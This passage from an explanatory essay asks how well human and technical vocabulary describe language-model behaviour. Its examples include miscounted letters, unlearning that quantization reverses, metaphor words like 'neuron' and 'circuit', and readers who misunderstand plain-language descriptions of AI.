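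This defence works fairly well for the Karpathy error, because a person who had to name a colleague's paper might also come up with a famous one from the same field. It works poorly for DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", because anyone who can write an essay can count the letters in a word, whereas the model receives tokens rather than letters.

Human terms seem to work less well for an engineer's direct changes to a model's weights than for behaviour the model picked up from human text. For example, after gradient ascent was used to make a model unlearn the Harry Potter novels, rounding its weights to 4 bits brought much of the text back. Nothing in human writing about forgetting would lead us to expect this, because people don't recover a novel by storing their memories less precisely.

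### Technical words that claim too much

Mechanistic words can also suggest more than the evidence shows. Inie and colleagues class "neuron" and "synapse" as biological metaphors. In a language model, a neuron is just one number in a long list.

"Circuit" suggests a complete wiring diagram, which Lindsey and colleagues don't claim to have. "Removal" often describes only the engineers' goal, as in Ren and colleagues' classification of gradient ascent. Even "represents" needs care because, as Freire and colleagues point out, two models can have similarly arranged activations while responding to different properties of their input.

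A technical phrase can also be accurate but explain little. Ibrahim and Cheng attribute hallucination to next-token prediction, while admitting that this may oversimplify. Models produce correct answers the same way, so the phrase doesn't explain why Claude invented an answer about Karpathy but declined to give one about Batson.

Readers can misunderstand technical words as well. Some of Inie and colleagues' participants didn't realise that the plainer descriptions referred to AI. One read that an email program used "automatic pattern matching" and wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another preferred a legal program because it "doesn't use neural networks", although the researchers had only renamed them "weighted networks".
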